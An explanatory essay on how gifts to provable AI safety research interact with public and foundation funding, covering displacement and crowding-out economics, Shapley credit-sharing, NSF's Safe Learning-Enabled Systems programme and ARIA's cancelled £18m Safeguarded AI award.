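A funder can sometimes avoid guessing by making a gift conditional. After the American government cut foreign aid in 2025, GiveWell committed about $12m to malaria prevention, to be paid only if promised American money failed to arrive. A donor could make a similar promise to a verification team whose public grant is under review, but officials might hear of the promise and cancel the grant because of it.

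### The hidden zero

For someone with £10,000 to give, the funder most likely to step in may be a much richer philanthropist. Budolfson and Spears (2019), in *The hidden zero problem*, calculate the good done by a donated dollar as the product of three factors:

- the good done by each extra unit of the charity's activity
- the extra activity from each extra dollar in its budget
- the extra budget from each dollar that an individual donates

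If the last factor is zero, so is the product, however good the charity is. This can happen when billionaires top up charities to a set target. Suppose a verification charity needs £2m and a foundation has decided to cover whatever is missing. If a small donor gives £10,000, the foundation gives £10,000 less, and the charity still has £2m. Budolfson and Spears ask only what an ordinary donor has reason to do. They do not argue that such charities should close or do something else.

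IEET, a technology and ethics think tank, published an earlier version of the worry. It pointed out that the top charities can use only limited sums, that large donors pay attention to the same recommendations or similar evidence, and that these donors have far more money than the charities need. The last condition clearly holds for provable safety, given how much Coefficient has to spend, but it is much less clear that Coefficient would fill any particular gap.

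The most important reply is that the foundation still has its £10,000. When f = 1 in the displacement formula, the gift is worth d, which is zero only if the foundation does nothing useful with the money. In GiveWell's example, someone donates $50 to a vitamin A programme that GiveWell was going to fund anyway, so GiveWell has $50 more for bednets, the next item on its list. *GiveWell just announced the biggest grant in its history* estimates that money freed this way currently pays for grants at about six times GiveWell's benchmark.

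*Risk-neutral donors should plan to make bets at the margin* goes further, arguing that small donors should expect their gifts to do at least as much good as a giant foundation's last dollar, and should look for something better. Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, describes how Open Philanthropy tried to equalise the value of its last dollar across causes. To the extent that it succeeds, a small donor who displaces its money from one field loses little, because that money will do about as much good in another.

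This reply works only if the large donor spends the savings well. If the large donor simply gives less, the small donor has in effect funded the large donor's personal spending. And if the money stays in an endowment for 20 years, it may arrive too late to affect AI safety.

Large donors also don't always fill gaps in the way the argument requires. Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz, once linked its gifts to the size of the gaps at GiveWell's top charities. According to a later note on GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015), it has given since 2016 from a budget that does not depend on the gaps, so another donor's small gift is much less likely to lead it to give less to the same charity.

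Before that, Good Ventures tried "splitting", paying for only half of a charity's funding gap so that a small donor's dollar would add a full dollar to the charity's budget. *How should large donors coordinate with small donors* questioned whether half was the right share, and *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (2016) found a more basic problem.

Suppose the gap is £2m, the foundation pays £1m and a small donor gives £100,000. At the end of the year £900,000 is still missing, compared with £1m if the small donor had given nothing. If the gap carries over, the foundation pays half of the remainder the next year, which is £450,000 instead of £500,000. The small gift therefore displaces £50,000 of the foundation's money in the second year.

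ARIA is less likely than a foundation of this kind to cancel out a gift without the donor noticing, because it awards money through calls for proposals and does not promise to top anyone up. A gift to a mathematician whom no open call would fund can't displace an ARIA grant, although it might still displace one from Coefficient.

### When two funders both claim the result

Suppose a verifier costs £1m. A government agency and a foundation each pay £500,000, and neither could have built it alone. Each can truthfully claim that the verifier would not exist without its money. If both list the verifier in their annual reports, a reader who adds up the reports will count it twice.

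The same thing can make good results look cheaper than they are. In another of Sempere's examples, saving a life takes four organisations that each spend $5,000. Each can report a cost of $5,000 per life, although saving the life cost $20,000 in total.

The Shapley value, a concept from cooperative game theory, divides the credit so that the shares add up to the total. Imagine the funders joining the project in every possible order, note how much each adds when it arrives, and take the average. For two funders, A and B, this gives

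A's share = ½[v(A) + v(A and B) − v(B)],

where v is the value that a funder or group can achieve without the others. Suppose the verifier is worth 15 million units of good. Either funder alone achieves nothing, so each gets credit for 7.5 million. Funders who contribute equally get equal shares, and nobody gains credit by waiting to go last.

The Shapley value also works when the usual comparison gives too little credit. Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus, and if either had never lived, the other would still have invented it. The counterfactual impact of each was therefore zero, even though somebody deserves credit for calculus. The Shapley value gives each half the credit.

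Sempere thinks donors should also use Shapley values to decide what to fund. Suppose Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Together they can pay for a project worth 15, or each can pay for a separate project worth 10. If both back the joint project, each claims an impact of 15, which is more than 10, so neither leaves. They end up with 15 when they could have had 20. If they compared their Shapley shares of 7.5 with 10, both would move to the separate projects.

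That works only if both of them move their money. If Bob has already paid for half of the joint project and can't get the money back, Alice adds 15 by joining and 10 by going elsewhere. If she counted only her 7.5 share, she would go elsewhere, and the total would fall from 15 to 10. Alice and Bob needed to discuss at the start how to spend their combined $2,000.

A donor who goes by credit can also end up funding something that would happen anyway. Suppose the agency and a donor could each build a verifier worth 30 alone, and the agency is 95% likely to do so. The donor's Shapley share would be 15, which looks better than a neglected project worth 10. But paying for the verifier adds only 5% of 30, or 1.5, plus whatever good the agency does with the money it saves. The neglected project is the better choice unless the agency has an excellent alternative use for that money.

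Shapley shares also depend on how one counts the parties. In Sempere's vaccination example, the charity gets credit for 250,000 of the 500,000 extra vaccinations if the government counts as a single party. If the government counts as ten bodies that are all essential, the charity's credit falls to about 45,000 and its cost per vaccination rises from 40 cents to $2.20, even though it has done the same work. In Britain, the credit due to a donor would depend on whether ARIA, its parent department and the Treasury count as one funder or three.

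Côté and Steuwer also object that Shapley values can't be calculated in practice for work with unknown tipping points, because nobody knows what every possible group of funders would have achieved.

Funders can still use the method to report a joint success or negotiate who pays for it. Sempere imagines a charity that spends $1m on bednets. Britain's former aid department would otherwise have paid $500,000 towards them, but instead spends that money on something half as valuable. The charity's Shapley value is $875,000 worth of bednets. But its decision to pay added only $750,000 worth, which is the figure to compare with its other possible uses of the $1m.

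## Does government money displace private giving or attract it?

To use the displacement formula, a donor needs an estimate of the displacement share. Economists have studied how private giving responds to public money since the 1980s, but for food banks, housing charities and universities rather than AI safety. Their simplest theory predicts that each public pound displaces a private one. Most of their data don't fit this prediction, and the reasons help to show what might happen in a field as small as provable safety.

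### Two donors and a tax

Suppose two donors have £90,000 each and both want a verification laboratory to succeed. Each divides the money between private spending, x, and a gift to the laboratory, whose total budget is G. Each chooses the split that maximises ln x + ln G, taking the other's gift as given, as in the 1986 model by Bergstrom, Blume and Varian that MIT OpenCourseWare's *Public Goods* sets out.

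A donor with these preferences keeps giving until their private spending, x, equals the laboratory's total funding, G. The combined £180,000 therefore splits into three equal parts, with £60,000 of private spending for each of the two donors and £60,000 for the laboratory. Each donor gives £30,000.

Now the government taxes each donor £10,000 and gives the £20,000 to the laboratory. If neither donor reacted, the laboratory would have £80,000 and each donor would have £50,000 left to spend. Both donors wanted the laboratory to have less and themselves to have more, so each cuts their gift by £10,000. The laboratory ends up with £60,000 again, and the only change is that a third of it now comes from the government.

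Economists call this the neutrality result. Warr and Roberts derived versions of it in the early 1980s. The result holds even if one donor pays the whole tax, because that donor then gives £10,000 and the other still gives £30,000.

| Who pays the tax | Private gifts | Public grant | Laboratory's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | £60,000 | None | £60,000 |
| Each donor pays £10,000 | £40,000 | £20,000 | £60,000 |
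| One donor pays £20,000 | £40,000 | £20,000 | £60,000 |
| An outsider pays £20,000 | £46,700 | £20,000 | £66,700 |
| Each donor pays £40,000 | None | £80,000 | £80,000 |

Subsidising gifts doesn't help either, according to *Public Goods Voluntary Provision* (2017), a set of University of Pisa lecture notes. If the government refunds a quarter of every gift out of the same tax, a donor who gives an extra £100 gets £25 back, but the government has £25 less for the laboratory. The donor has paid £75 and the laboratory has gained £75, so a donor who understands the government's budget has no new reason to give.

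The last two rows of the table show where neutrality fails. If the tax falls on an outsider who doesn't care about the laboratory, it doesn't make the donors poorer. They still cut their gifts by £13,300 between them, because the laboratory needs their money less, but the remaining third of the grant is new money. ARIA's case is closer to this one, because millions of taxpayers pay for its £59m and hardly any of them would otherwise have given to provable safety.

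In the last row, the tax is so high that both donors stop giving. They can't cut their gifts below zero, so any further public money adds to the laboratory's budget in full. Public money therefore can't displace more than donors would have given without it. If philanthropists would have given provable safety £3m a year without ARIA, then ARIA's yearly average of £17m could displace at most that £3m, and at least £14m would be new to the field.

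### Why donors might keep giving

The model assumes that donors care only about the laboratory's total budget, not where the money comes from. The economist Andreoni argued in 1988 that this assumption leads to absurd predictions, such as that moving income from one donor to another would leave both donors' private spending unchanged. He proposed that people also get a "warm glow" from giving. A tax is a poor substitute for a gift because paying it doesn't produce the same feeling.

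The example includes a warm glow if each donor maximises ln x + ln G + ln g, where g is the donor's own gift. Without a tax, each gives £54,000. If the government taxes each of them £10,000, each gives about £46,800. The public grant of £20,000 therefore displaces about £14,300 of private giving, or 72% of the grant, instead of the whole amount. A stronger warm glow would reduce the displacement further.

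Andreoni (2019), in *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?*, points out that charities would have little use for fundraisers if donors cared only about total funding. He also describes two ways a public grant can attract private money.

Government money can attract private giving to projects with high fixed costs. If a new building costs more than any single donor can pay, each donor may give nothing because the others are giving nothing. Fundraisers avoid this by collecting about 30% of the target from a few large donors before they announce the campaign. A government grant can also convince later donors that the project will go ahead, but if the grant is large relative to the cost, it can also replace their gifts.

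A grant can also be evidence to donors that a charity is good. Charities all claim to do excellent work, and outsiders can't easily check. If a government or major donor examines a charity and then commits a large sum, other donors have a reason to believe the charity's claim. This effect should be strongest when donors know least about the charity's work.

### What charities do after they win a grant

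These effects are hard to measure in real charities because the same events often raise or lower public and private funding together. After a hurricane, the government and the public both give more to the Red Cross, so a simple comparison makes it look as if grants attract donations. To avoid this, economists look for an "instrument", something that changes a charity's grants but has no other influence on its donations.

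Payne used this method in 1998 on the tax records of American charities, with total government payments to individuals in each state as her instrument. *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?* (Andreoni and Payne, 2011) reports that using the instrument raised her estimate of displacement from zero to about 50%.

Andreoni and Payne examined tax returns from 1985 to 2002 for 8,062 American charities that worked on problems such as housing, hunger, crime and unemployment. As an instrument for government grants, they used the seniority of each state's members of Congress, who influence where federal money goes. They found that a $1,000 grant reduced private donations by about $757, whereas the data without the instrument had shown a rise of $25.

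They then estimated how much of the fall came from donors and how much from the charities, and found that reduced fundraising accounted for all of it. After a $1,000 grant, the average charity spent $141 less on fundraising. Each dollar of fundraising had brought in about $5.64, so this cut alone would cost the charity about $800 in donations, slightly more than the whole fall. Apart from the effect of reduced fundraising, donors gave about $40 more.

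One reason a charity would give up $5.64 in donations to save a dollar on fundraising is that most charities set a yearly target and stop raising money when they reach it, according to Andreoni. Rating agencies also mark charities down for high fundraising costs. In an earlier study, Andreoni and Payne found that grants reduced fundraising by 52% at arts organisations and 32% at social service organisations.

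The estimate of 76% displacement is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 18% to well over 100%. Leaving out charities that deal with crime lowers the estimate to 55%, and adding environmental charities raises it to 126%. The instrument is also odd, because states with more senior members of Congress got smaller grants, not larger ones. The explanation is more robust than the estimate, since reduced fundraising accounted for at least 72% of the fall in private giving in every version of the analysis.

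Andreoni and Payne, in *Crowding Out Charitable Contributions in Canada*, used data that distinguish between kinds of donor, covering more than 6,000 charities over periods of up to 15 years. Overall displacement was close to 100%, but direct gifts from individuals hardly changed. Charities instead lost income from fundraising events and from other charities. Foundations in Canada are registered charities, so some of the lost money may have come from professional grantmakers, who are more likely than the public to notice a government grant.

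The best comparison comes from Britain, where a panel scored charities' applications for National Lottery grants of more than £60,000. Andreoni, Payne and Smith studied over 5,000 applications from 2002 to 2005. Some charities won grants while others with similar scores did not, so the researchers could compare how the two groups' incomes changed after the decision.

Andreoni reports that winning a grant raised a charity's total income and did not fully displace its other funding. The grants may even have attracted some other money, especially to charities with incomes below £1m a year, and the benefit lasted well beyond the year of the award. Most applicants wanted the money for a distinct new activity, which fits the idea that a grant can get a project started. Andreoni compares charities that applied for the same grants, which is more convincing than relying on the careers of American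 politicians.

If grants act as a sign of quality, they should matter most to charities that few people have heard of. Heutel tested this in 2014 and found that government funding and private donations were more positively correlated among younger charities, according to de Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking's *Crowding-out or crowding-in*. This supports the theory but doesn't prove it, because a promising young charity might attract both kinds of funder on its merits.

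De Wit and colleagues cite experiments in which business funding led individuals to give less, perhaps because they suspected that the business would influence the charity. An AI safety group that takes money from an AI company could lose individual donations in the same way.

### Why laboratory results differ from real life

Economists have also tested the neutrality result in experiments. IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?* describes one of the first, in which students could share money with an anonymous partner. Some givers started with $18 and their partners with $2. Others started with $15 and their partners with $5, as if a tax had already moved $3 from giver to partner. A giver who cared only about the final split would hand over $3 less in the second case. The students gave less in that case, but the drop was smaller than $3.

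*Government support and charitable donations* (De Wit and Bekkers, 2017) combined the results of many such experiments with those of studies on real donations. In the experiments, an extra $1 of government support reduced private gifts by an average of 64 cents. In the studies on real donations, it was associated with a 6-cent increase.

De Wit and colleagues think the conditions of the experiments explain part of the gap. A volunteer in a laboratory plays with only a few other people, and the experimenter makes the tax obvious. Outside the laboratory, a charity may have thousands of donors, and surveys show that they know very little about its government funding, so they can't react to grants they haven't heard of.

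Part of the gap probably comes from an error in the studies of real donations. Many of them had no good way to correct for the hurricane problem, which makes grants seem to attract more donations than they do. When Andreoni and Payne corrected for it, their estimate changed from a gain of 2.5 cents per dollar to a loss of 76 cents. The average rise of 6 cents is therefore probably too high, although the British lottery study shows that a careful comparison can still find crowding in.

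Results also differ by field and by the type of support. Private donations to education fell by 8% in American states that used lottery revenue to fund education, according to a study described in IZA World of Labor. A study of 19 countries found that private giving rose with government spending, most strongly in fields such as education, research and the environment. When governments spent more on basic welfare, donors gave more to other causes.

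De Wit and colleagues conclude that there is little point in looking for a single crowding-out effect, so a donor in AI safety can't simply put an average from this literature into the displacement formula. Studies of scientific research at least cover work more like AI safety.

### Does public research money attract private research money?

Most studies of research funding have found that public money attracts private money. Payne, who had found substantial displacement among charities in general, reported in 2001 that federal research funding attracted donations to American universities. Diamond estimated that an extra $1 of federal spending on basic research brought in 62 cents from industry. But companies usually fund research in the hope of profit, so Diamond's result is weak evidence of how philanthropists would respond.

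In *Federal Life Sciences Funding and University R&D*, Blume-Kohout, Kumar and Sood estimated that each extra federal dollar for life sciences research at universities led to 33 cents from other sources, including state governments and private funders. They lowered the estimate to 26 cents in a later version. The effect was larger at lower-ranked universities and at those that had received less money in the past, which suggests that other funders treated a federal grant as a sign of quality.

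The pattern partly reversed when federal money became scarcer. The budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, doubled between 1998 and 2003, and federal and nonfederal funding rose together. Blume-Kohout and her colleagues found that from 2004 to 2010, nonfederal money substituted for federal grants at the most research-intensive universities but continued to follow federal money at the rest.

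*The Domino Effects of Federal Research Funding* (Lanahan, Graddy-Reed and Feldman, 2016) examines nonprofit funding separately from other sources, using annual survey data from 2010 to 2014 on 3,460 university departments, or rough equivalents, at 266 American institutions. A 1% rise in a department's federal funding was associated with rises of 0.41% in its nonprofit funding, 0.47% in its industry funding and 0.22% in its state and local government funding.

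These percentages make the effect look larger than it is. The federal government paid for 63% of university research and nonprofits for only 5% to 6%, so a 0.41% rise in nonprofit funding adds only 3 or 4 cents for each extra federal dollar. Lanahan and colleagues give a more favourable example from the life sciences at public universities, where about $224,000 of federal money was associated with $12,800 from nonprofits, or nearly 6 cents per dollar. If ARIA's £59m attracted 4 to 6 pence per pound, nonprofits would add roughly £2m to £4m.

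Their results for mathematics and computer science, the fields closest to provable safety, are mixed. They found no reliable effect across all departments in those fields, but among departments in the top quarter for research spending, a 1% rise in federal money went with a 1.06% rise in nonprofit money. Blume-Kohout and her colleagues found the opposite pattern in the life sciences, where weaker universities gained most. A donor could use one study to argue that ARIA's grants will help a leading laboratory raise money, or the other to argue that they will help an obscure one.

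Lanahan and colleagues do not claim that federal money caused the increases. They controlled for earlier funding and for lasting differences between departments, but their model failed a standard test of whether its instruments were valid. A department that hires a brilliant researcher may win more money from all funders at once. These studies also measure funding rather than discoveries, and some of the extra money may only raise scientists' pay.

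### Do philanthropists fill the gaps?

If public money attracts philanthropists to a field, they may neglect the same fields the government does. *Evaluating the Role of Science Philanthropy in American Research Universities* (Murray, 2013) compared how federal research funding and private gifts of more than $10m were divided between fields.

| Field | Share of federal money, 2008 | Share of large private gifts, 2005–11 |
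|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 35% | 57% |
| Life sciences | 26% | 15% |
| Engineering and architecture | 15% | 12% |
| Physical sciences, mathematics and computer science | 14% | 4% |
| Energy and environment | 6% | 4% |
| Social science | 5% | 8% |

Medicine received the largest share of government funding and an even larger share of donors' funding. Mathematics, computer science and the physical sciences together received a smaller share from donors than from the government. Murray concludes that most philanthropists give to fields that already have plenty of money. On this evidence, donors are unlikely to replace government grants that mathematicians lose.

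The comparison can't show that donors were following the government. Both may have favoured medicine because voters and wealthy donors fear cancer. Broad categories also hide gaps within a field. The Gates Foundation transformed malaria research, which governments had neglected, but Murray's table would count such money only as more funding for medicine.

Donors have sometimes supported research that the government publicly declined to fund. In 2001 the Bush administration restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells but left private funding alone. Harvard scientists turned to wealthy individuals, and a $5m challenge grant from Howard and Stella Heffron helped their new institute raise more than $40m in under two years. Because the federal restriction was public, these donors could be fairly sure that they were not replacing government money.

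Donors who look for neglected areas are more common in AI safety than in American science as a whole. Coefficient, for example, looks for areas where its money will do an unusually large amount of good, and others have often neglected these areas. Murray's findings about people who gave $10m to their old university's cancer centre may therefore be a poor guide to how Coefficient would treat verification research.

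### What happens to rejected applicants

A private gift to a researcher whom the government has turned down can't displace a public grant, but the researcher might have found another private funder without the gift.

Jacob and Lefgren, in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, studied every application to the NIH for its standard research grants and postdoctoral fellowships from 1980 to 2000. They compared applicants who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost. Winning led to only about one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of 7% for the standard grants and 20% for the fellowships.

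One explanation given in the study is that many rejected applicants found money elsewhere and carried on. If so, a donor who rescues a rejected project may often displace another private funder. But the small effect could also mean that the money made little difference to the number of papers, so the study doesn't show how often rejected applicants found other funding.

Evidence on early-career researchers points the other way. Williams reports in *Study: Winning an Early-Career Research Grant Begets More Funding* that applicants who narrowly missed an important award won half as much grant money over the next eight years as those who narrowly won it, partly because they applied for fewer grants. A gift to an early-career researcher who is about to give up may therefore add more than a gift to an established professor with several other applications under way.

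The number of possible funders also matters. American biomedical researchers can apply to many foundations and disease charities. Researchers who work on proofs about neural networks have far fewer options, so rejection by ARIA is more likely to end a project.

### When the government cuts its spending

The neutrality result applies to cuts in government funding as well as increases. If donors cared only about the total, they would replace all the money that a government withdrew. Whether they do is an urgent question in the United States because of the recent cuts and threats to federal science funding.

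At a May 2026 forum held by URA, an association of research universities, speakers from universities and foundations said philanthropy's role was growing but still limited (URA, 2026). They also said uncertainty about federal support was straining the old arrangement, in which the government paid for most research and philanthropists added to it. These are the impressions of people who give or receive the money, and they don't show how much of the lost funding donors replaced.

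Donors could probably not replace much lost federal funding. On the shares that Lanahan and colleagues give for 2010 to 2014, a 10% federal cut would remove 6.3% of all the money for university research. Nonprofits supplied less than 6.3% in total, so they would have to more than double their spending to replace the loss. Lanahan and colleagues expect other funders to cut back too, because the different sources tended to rise and fall together in their data.

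Charities don't always replace lost public money. Those in the United States and Canada stepped up their fundraising when government support fell. But de Wit and colleagues report that Schubert and Boenigk found cuts in Germany started a downward spiral, in which charities had more and more trouble raising money. A charity needs staff to write applications and court donors, and the grant it lost may have paid their salaries.

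Provable safety is a small enough field that Coefficient alone could easily afford to replace ARIA's spending, though it might not want to.

### When private gifts let governments spend less

Governments can also react to donors. Becker and Lindsay (1994) and Sav (2012) found that private giving to American higher education led governments to reduce their subsidies. Sav, as quoted by de Wit and colleagues, argues that gifts to universities give politicians "opportunities for reallocating tax supplied dollars" towards things that win more votes.

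Murray raises the policy question of whether officials should move public money from a field that philanthropists already support generously to another. That might be good management for the government, but the gifts would then have added less to the first field than they seemed to.

The order of events is a poor guide to what caused what. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and other donors gave over $60m towards a telescope in California that searches for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence. In 2008 the state and federal governments cut their support, and Allen gave more to make up for it. The governments may have felt able to cut their support because Allen could replace the money. But California had a budget deficit, and the telescope had performed worse than expected, so the governments might have done so anyway.

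Private money can also persuade a government to spend. In 2011 three private funders of neuroscience, including the Kavli Foundation, organised a meeting between neuroscientists and nanotechnology experts. According to *Science Philanthropy’s Implications for American Leadership in Innovation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, that meeting and the work that followed it catalysed the BRAIN Initiative, a large research programme with both public and private funding. Some of the public money might have gone to neuroscience anyway, but a meeting costs so little that this one would have been worthwhile even if the donors influenced only a tiny part of the programme.

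The two kinds of gift differ in what they leave for the government to fund. A donation towards a university's running costs covers expenses that the state would otherwise face. The Kavli meeting produced a plan for research that still needed funding. A donor who wants public money for provable safety would therefore do better to pay for early results or a detailed proposal than for salaries in a programme that the Treasury is about to review.

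### A small field with a few professional funders

A handful of large funders supply most of the private money for AI safety. They employ people to read applications and can easily find out what ARIA has funded. This makes them more like volunteers in an experiment than donors to an American food bank, who rarely know what grants it has received. The near-zero average effect found in studies of real donations therefore probably understates how strongly these funders react to government money.

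The 64-cent figure from the experiments doesn't apply directly to foundations, though. The volunteers had less to give because the experimenter had taken some of their money. De Wit and colleagues note that many countries exempt foundations from tax, so a foundation that gives less after a public grant does so because it thinks the field now needs less.

That reason alone can cause complete displacement. The donor in the earlier example would support provable safety until it had £12.5m a year. This donor gives £7.5m if the state provides £5m, and £6.5m if it provides £6m. Private gifts fall pound for pound, as Warr and Roberts predicted, even though nobody has taxed the donor.

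In the classic model, donors who cut their gifts spend more on themselves. A foundation that cuts a grant instead moves the money to its next-best project, which may also be in AI safety.

Real foundations respond less mechanically than this because they have staff who know the field, grantees who rely on them and reputations to protect. Much like a warm glow, these give a foundation reasons to keep funding a field when government money arrives. A programme officer who has spent three years learning about formal verification is unlikely to switch to biosecurity as soon as ARIA announces a new call.

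In provable AI safety, the fundraising effect that Andreoni and Payne found works through grant applications. A team that has won £600,000 from ARIA may stop applying for other grants, and Coefficient would then give it less without having decided to. A foundation can easily prevent this by asking the team what it would do with more money. Andreoni and Payne suggest that governments could require charities to match part of a grant with new donations, but for a team of three researchers, this might take more time than it is worth.

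ARIA's approval probably matters little to a foundation with its own verification experts, but it could matter much more to Anthropic's newly rich employees, many of whom have probably never assessed a proposal for a mathematical proof. If Heutel's results apply, a grant from ARIA would do most to attract donations from people like these, and to teams too new to have a reputation.

The statistics are least useful for predicting what any one funder will do. Unusual decisions tend to cancel out in a sample of 8,000 charities, but not among six large funders. If one of the six took up or dropped provable safety, private support for the field could double or halve.

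On the other hand, six funders can talk to one another. The neutrality result assumes that each donor treats the others' gifts as fixed, which is reasonable for strangers who give to the Red Cross. If ARIA and two foundations all like the same laboratory, each may hold back, hoping another will pay, and the laboratory may close while they wait. They can avoid this by agreeing in advance who will fund what. A smaller donor can also ask them about their plans, but should treat the answers with some caution, because a funder who hopes someone else will pay has good reason to sound undecided.

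## Have public AI safety programmes drawn in other money, and has it lasted?

Three public programmes have tried to combine state and private money for AI safety. America's National Science Foundation (NSF) took a gift from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, and awarded it together with its own money. ARIA offered £18m to a new organisation on condition that other funders contributed. AISI set up the Alignment Project, a joint fund with other governments, companies and charities.

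None of them offers a comparison like the one in the British lottery study. To judge whether the outside money was new to AI safety or came out of other safety work, a donor has to consider what each funder would probably have done with it otherwise.

### NSF and Open Philanthropy

In February 2023, NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) invited American universities and research nonprofits to apply for $20m over two years. A learning-enabled system is one with machine-learning parts, such as a self-driving car. Applicants had to define safety precisely for their system, list the assumptions it depended on and explain how they would show the system was safe. They could use mathematical proof, experiments or both.

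Open Philanthropy recommended a $5m grant for NSF to pass on to these projects. If the $20m included that grant, NSF planned to supply the other $15m, or three public dollars for every private one.

Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could observe the review process and read unattributed reviews, but NSF alone chose which proposals to fund. Nobody employed by either partner could take part in a proposal. NSF also barred applicants from volunteering their own money. This prevented rich universities from improving their chances by offering to share the cost, but it also meant the programme couldn't attract further money project by project.

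At the end of October 2023, NSF announced $10.9m for 11 projects, slightly more than the $10m and nine awards it had planned for the year. Six of the 11 project summaries mention guarantees, theoretical assurances or verification. For example, a Harvard team proposed mathematically rigorous ways of deploying generative AI, and one at the University of Pennsylvania sought safety guarantees for systems that learn by trial and error. Other projects had less to do with provable safety. Researchers at the University of Virginia planned to test driving software on rare but realistic scenarios and fix any failures.

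Open Philanthropy's $5m probably did not increase total funding for AI safety. It came from its programme on risks from advanced AI, so it would most likely have gone to another safety project otherwise. Any increase in the total had to come from NSF.

NSF may have moved its share of the safety programme's funding from other AI research. That share would have averaged $7.5m a year, less than 1% of the more than $800m the agency spent on AI in the 2023 fiscal year, according to GovCIO Media's *NSF funded 500 new AI programs in 2023 with more to come*. For a donor who cares about safety, the gain is larger if the money would otherwise have gone to faster image recognition than if it came from NSF's other work on trustworthy AI.

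Suppose that a dollar of this safety research does 10 units of good and a dollar of NSF's other research does 4. If the $5m gift persuaded NSF to move $15m from its other research to safety, each donated dollar did 10 + 3 × (10 − 4), or 28 units of good. If NSF would have spent its $15m on safety anyway, each donated dollar did 10. If NSF would have funded the whole $20m programme by itself, each donated dollar did only 4, because the gift just freed $5m for NSF's other research.

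No public evidence shows which of these happened. The partners may have influenced what NSF asked for, since in its call NSF mentions systems that competently pursue the wrong objective and asks for ways to reverse-engineer a model's internal logic. Those concerns are closer to the interests of AI safety funders than to ordinary reliability engineering. If so, the gift could have been valuable even without raising NSF's spending.

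The deadline for the second and last round was in January 2024, and NSF has since archived the call. NSF had offered money for only two fiscal years, so archiving the call didn't break a promise. But Mallon (2023), in *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*, called the awards "inaugural", which suggests a longer series than the two rounds in the call. The larger grants could last up to four years, so some from the first round could still be paying researchers in 2027.

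### ARIA's offer of £18m

ARIA wanted private money alongside its public grant. In June 2025 it invited applications to run a single organisation that would do all the machine-learning research for *Safeguarded AI*. The organisation would keep the most capable AI models in a secure facility and use them to produce narrower systems with mathematical guarantees. ARIA would pay it £18m over 2026 and 2027.

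The organisation had to be a British nonprofit with world-class computer security and a board whose only duty was to ensure that its technology served humanity. ARIA wouldn't pay a company or let a university host the work directly, though either could set up a separate nonprofit.

Applicants also needed written commitments from other funders worth at least 20% of ARIA's grant (£3.6m). These commitments could be conditional on ARIA making the award. ARIA expected the money to cover non-research running costs and add to the research budget. It also asked applicants how they would become independent of ARIA after the programme ended.

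ARIA had no such requirement for the teams building its software platform. Innovate UK Business Connect told those applicants that ARIA would pay up to 100% of their costs and that outside money was welcome but not essential. The difference makes sense if ARIA saw the platform as a project and the machine-learning group as an institution that should continue after its first grant ended.

On paper, the condition meant that each donated pound would release £5, since £3.6m in donations would release £18m. A fundraiser could have said that every donated pound meant £6 of funding for provable safety, including the pound itself.

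That figure holds only if ARIA would have kept its £18m without the donor's pledge. But another donor might have backed the same team, or ARIA might have chosen a rival team with its own supporters. If there was a 60% chance of either happening, the pledge had only a 40% chance of being decisive, and the expected leverage falls from 5 to 2.

ARIA also had other uses for the £18m. Suppose the new organisation would do 10 units of good per pound and ARIA's next choice would do 8. Each public pound that the pledge moved would then add 2 units instead of 10. With an expected leverage of 2, each donated pound would move two public pounds and so add 4 units through them. Simply counting five public pounds at full value would give 50.

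The donor's own pound counts as well. In the 40% of cases where the pledge is decisive, it does 10 units of good. In the rest, the pledge merely replaces other private money, which its owner can spend on something else, worth perhaps 9. Altogether the donated pound is worth

0.4 × (10 + 5 × 2) + 0.6 × 9 = 13.4 units.

The fundraiser's claim implies a value of 60. The gift is still better than an ordinary one worth 10, but its value depends heavily on what ARIA would otherwise do.

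| Value of ARIA's next choice, per pound | Value of a donated pound |
|---|---|
| 4 | 21.4 |
| 8 | 13.4 |
| 10 | 9.4 |
| 12 | 5.4 |

In the last row, ARIA's alternative is better than the organisation the donor wants to support, so the match does harm by diverting £18m from it.

### How ARIA came to cancel the award

Before making the award, ARIA (2025) offered to pay up to five teams, each of one or two full-time-equivalent staff, to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. Anyone could then compete for the £18m, with or without one of these planning grants. Applications were due on 1 October 2025.

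ARIA never made the award. Dalrymple, then the programme director, described the decision in an interview that ARIA published on 28 November. Dalrymple had mentioned to Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer that they would more likely than not reject every applicant. The technology officer asked why they shouldn't stop at once. Dalrymple had not realised they could stop so late in the process, but quickly agreed, and ARIA's chief executive approved the idea on a call.

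Dalrymple's reason was that AI was improving faster than expected. Each of the last four or five leading models had been more capable than Dalrymple had predicted, and measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, showed the same pattern. ARIA had planned to pay a team to develop skills that AI companies' models now seemed likely to gain "by default", so it decided to put the money into the toolkit those models would use.

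According to Ammann, an ARIA programme should seek something "unlikely to be achieved without ARIA's intervention". If companies were going to build the capability anyway, ARIA's £18m would have added little.

Later progress supports the forecast, at least for programming. Ammann cites an experiment in which the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit without human help. The researchers estimated that the job would have taken an engineer two to 17 weeks.

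However, the argument covers only part of what ARIA cancelled. Better commercial models may be able to write proofs, but they don't provide an independent nonprofit, a secure facility or a board with a duty to humanity. ARIA had wanted the organisation to set a standard for governance and security as well as do research, and faster progress at AI companies arguably made such a standard more useful.

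ARIA's decision to move the £18m to tooling also changes the leverage calculation, because it showed that ARIA now thought tooling was the better use of the money. If ARIA was right, the last row of the table applies, and a donor whose pledge had secured the award would have made the programme worse. Donors could hardly have known this in June, when ARIA still wanted to fund the organisation.

Dalrymple's remark about rejecting every applicant shows another weakness in the figure of 5. If there was a 45% chance of any award and five equally good teams were competing, a pledge to one team had a 9% chance of leading to a grant, and the expected public money per pledged pound was only 45p. A donor could have raised the chance to 45% by making the same pledge to all five teams. ARIA would fund at most one, so the donor would have paid no more than £3.6m.

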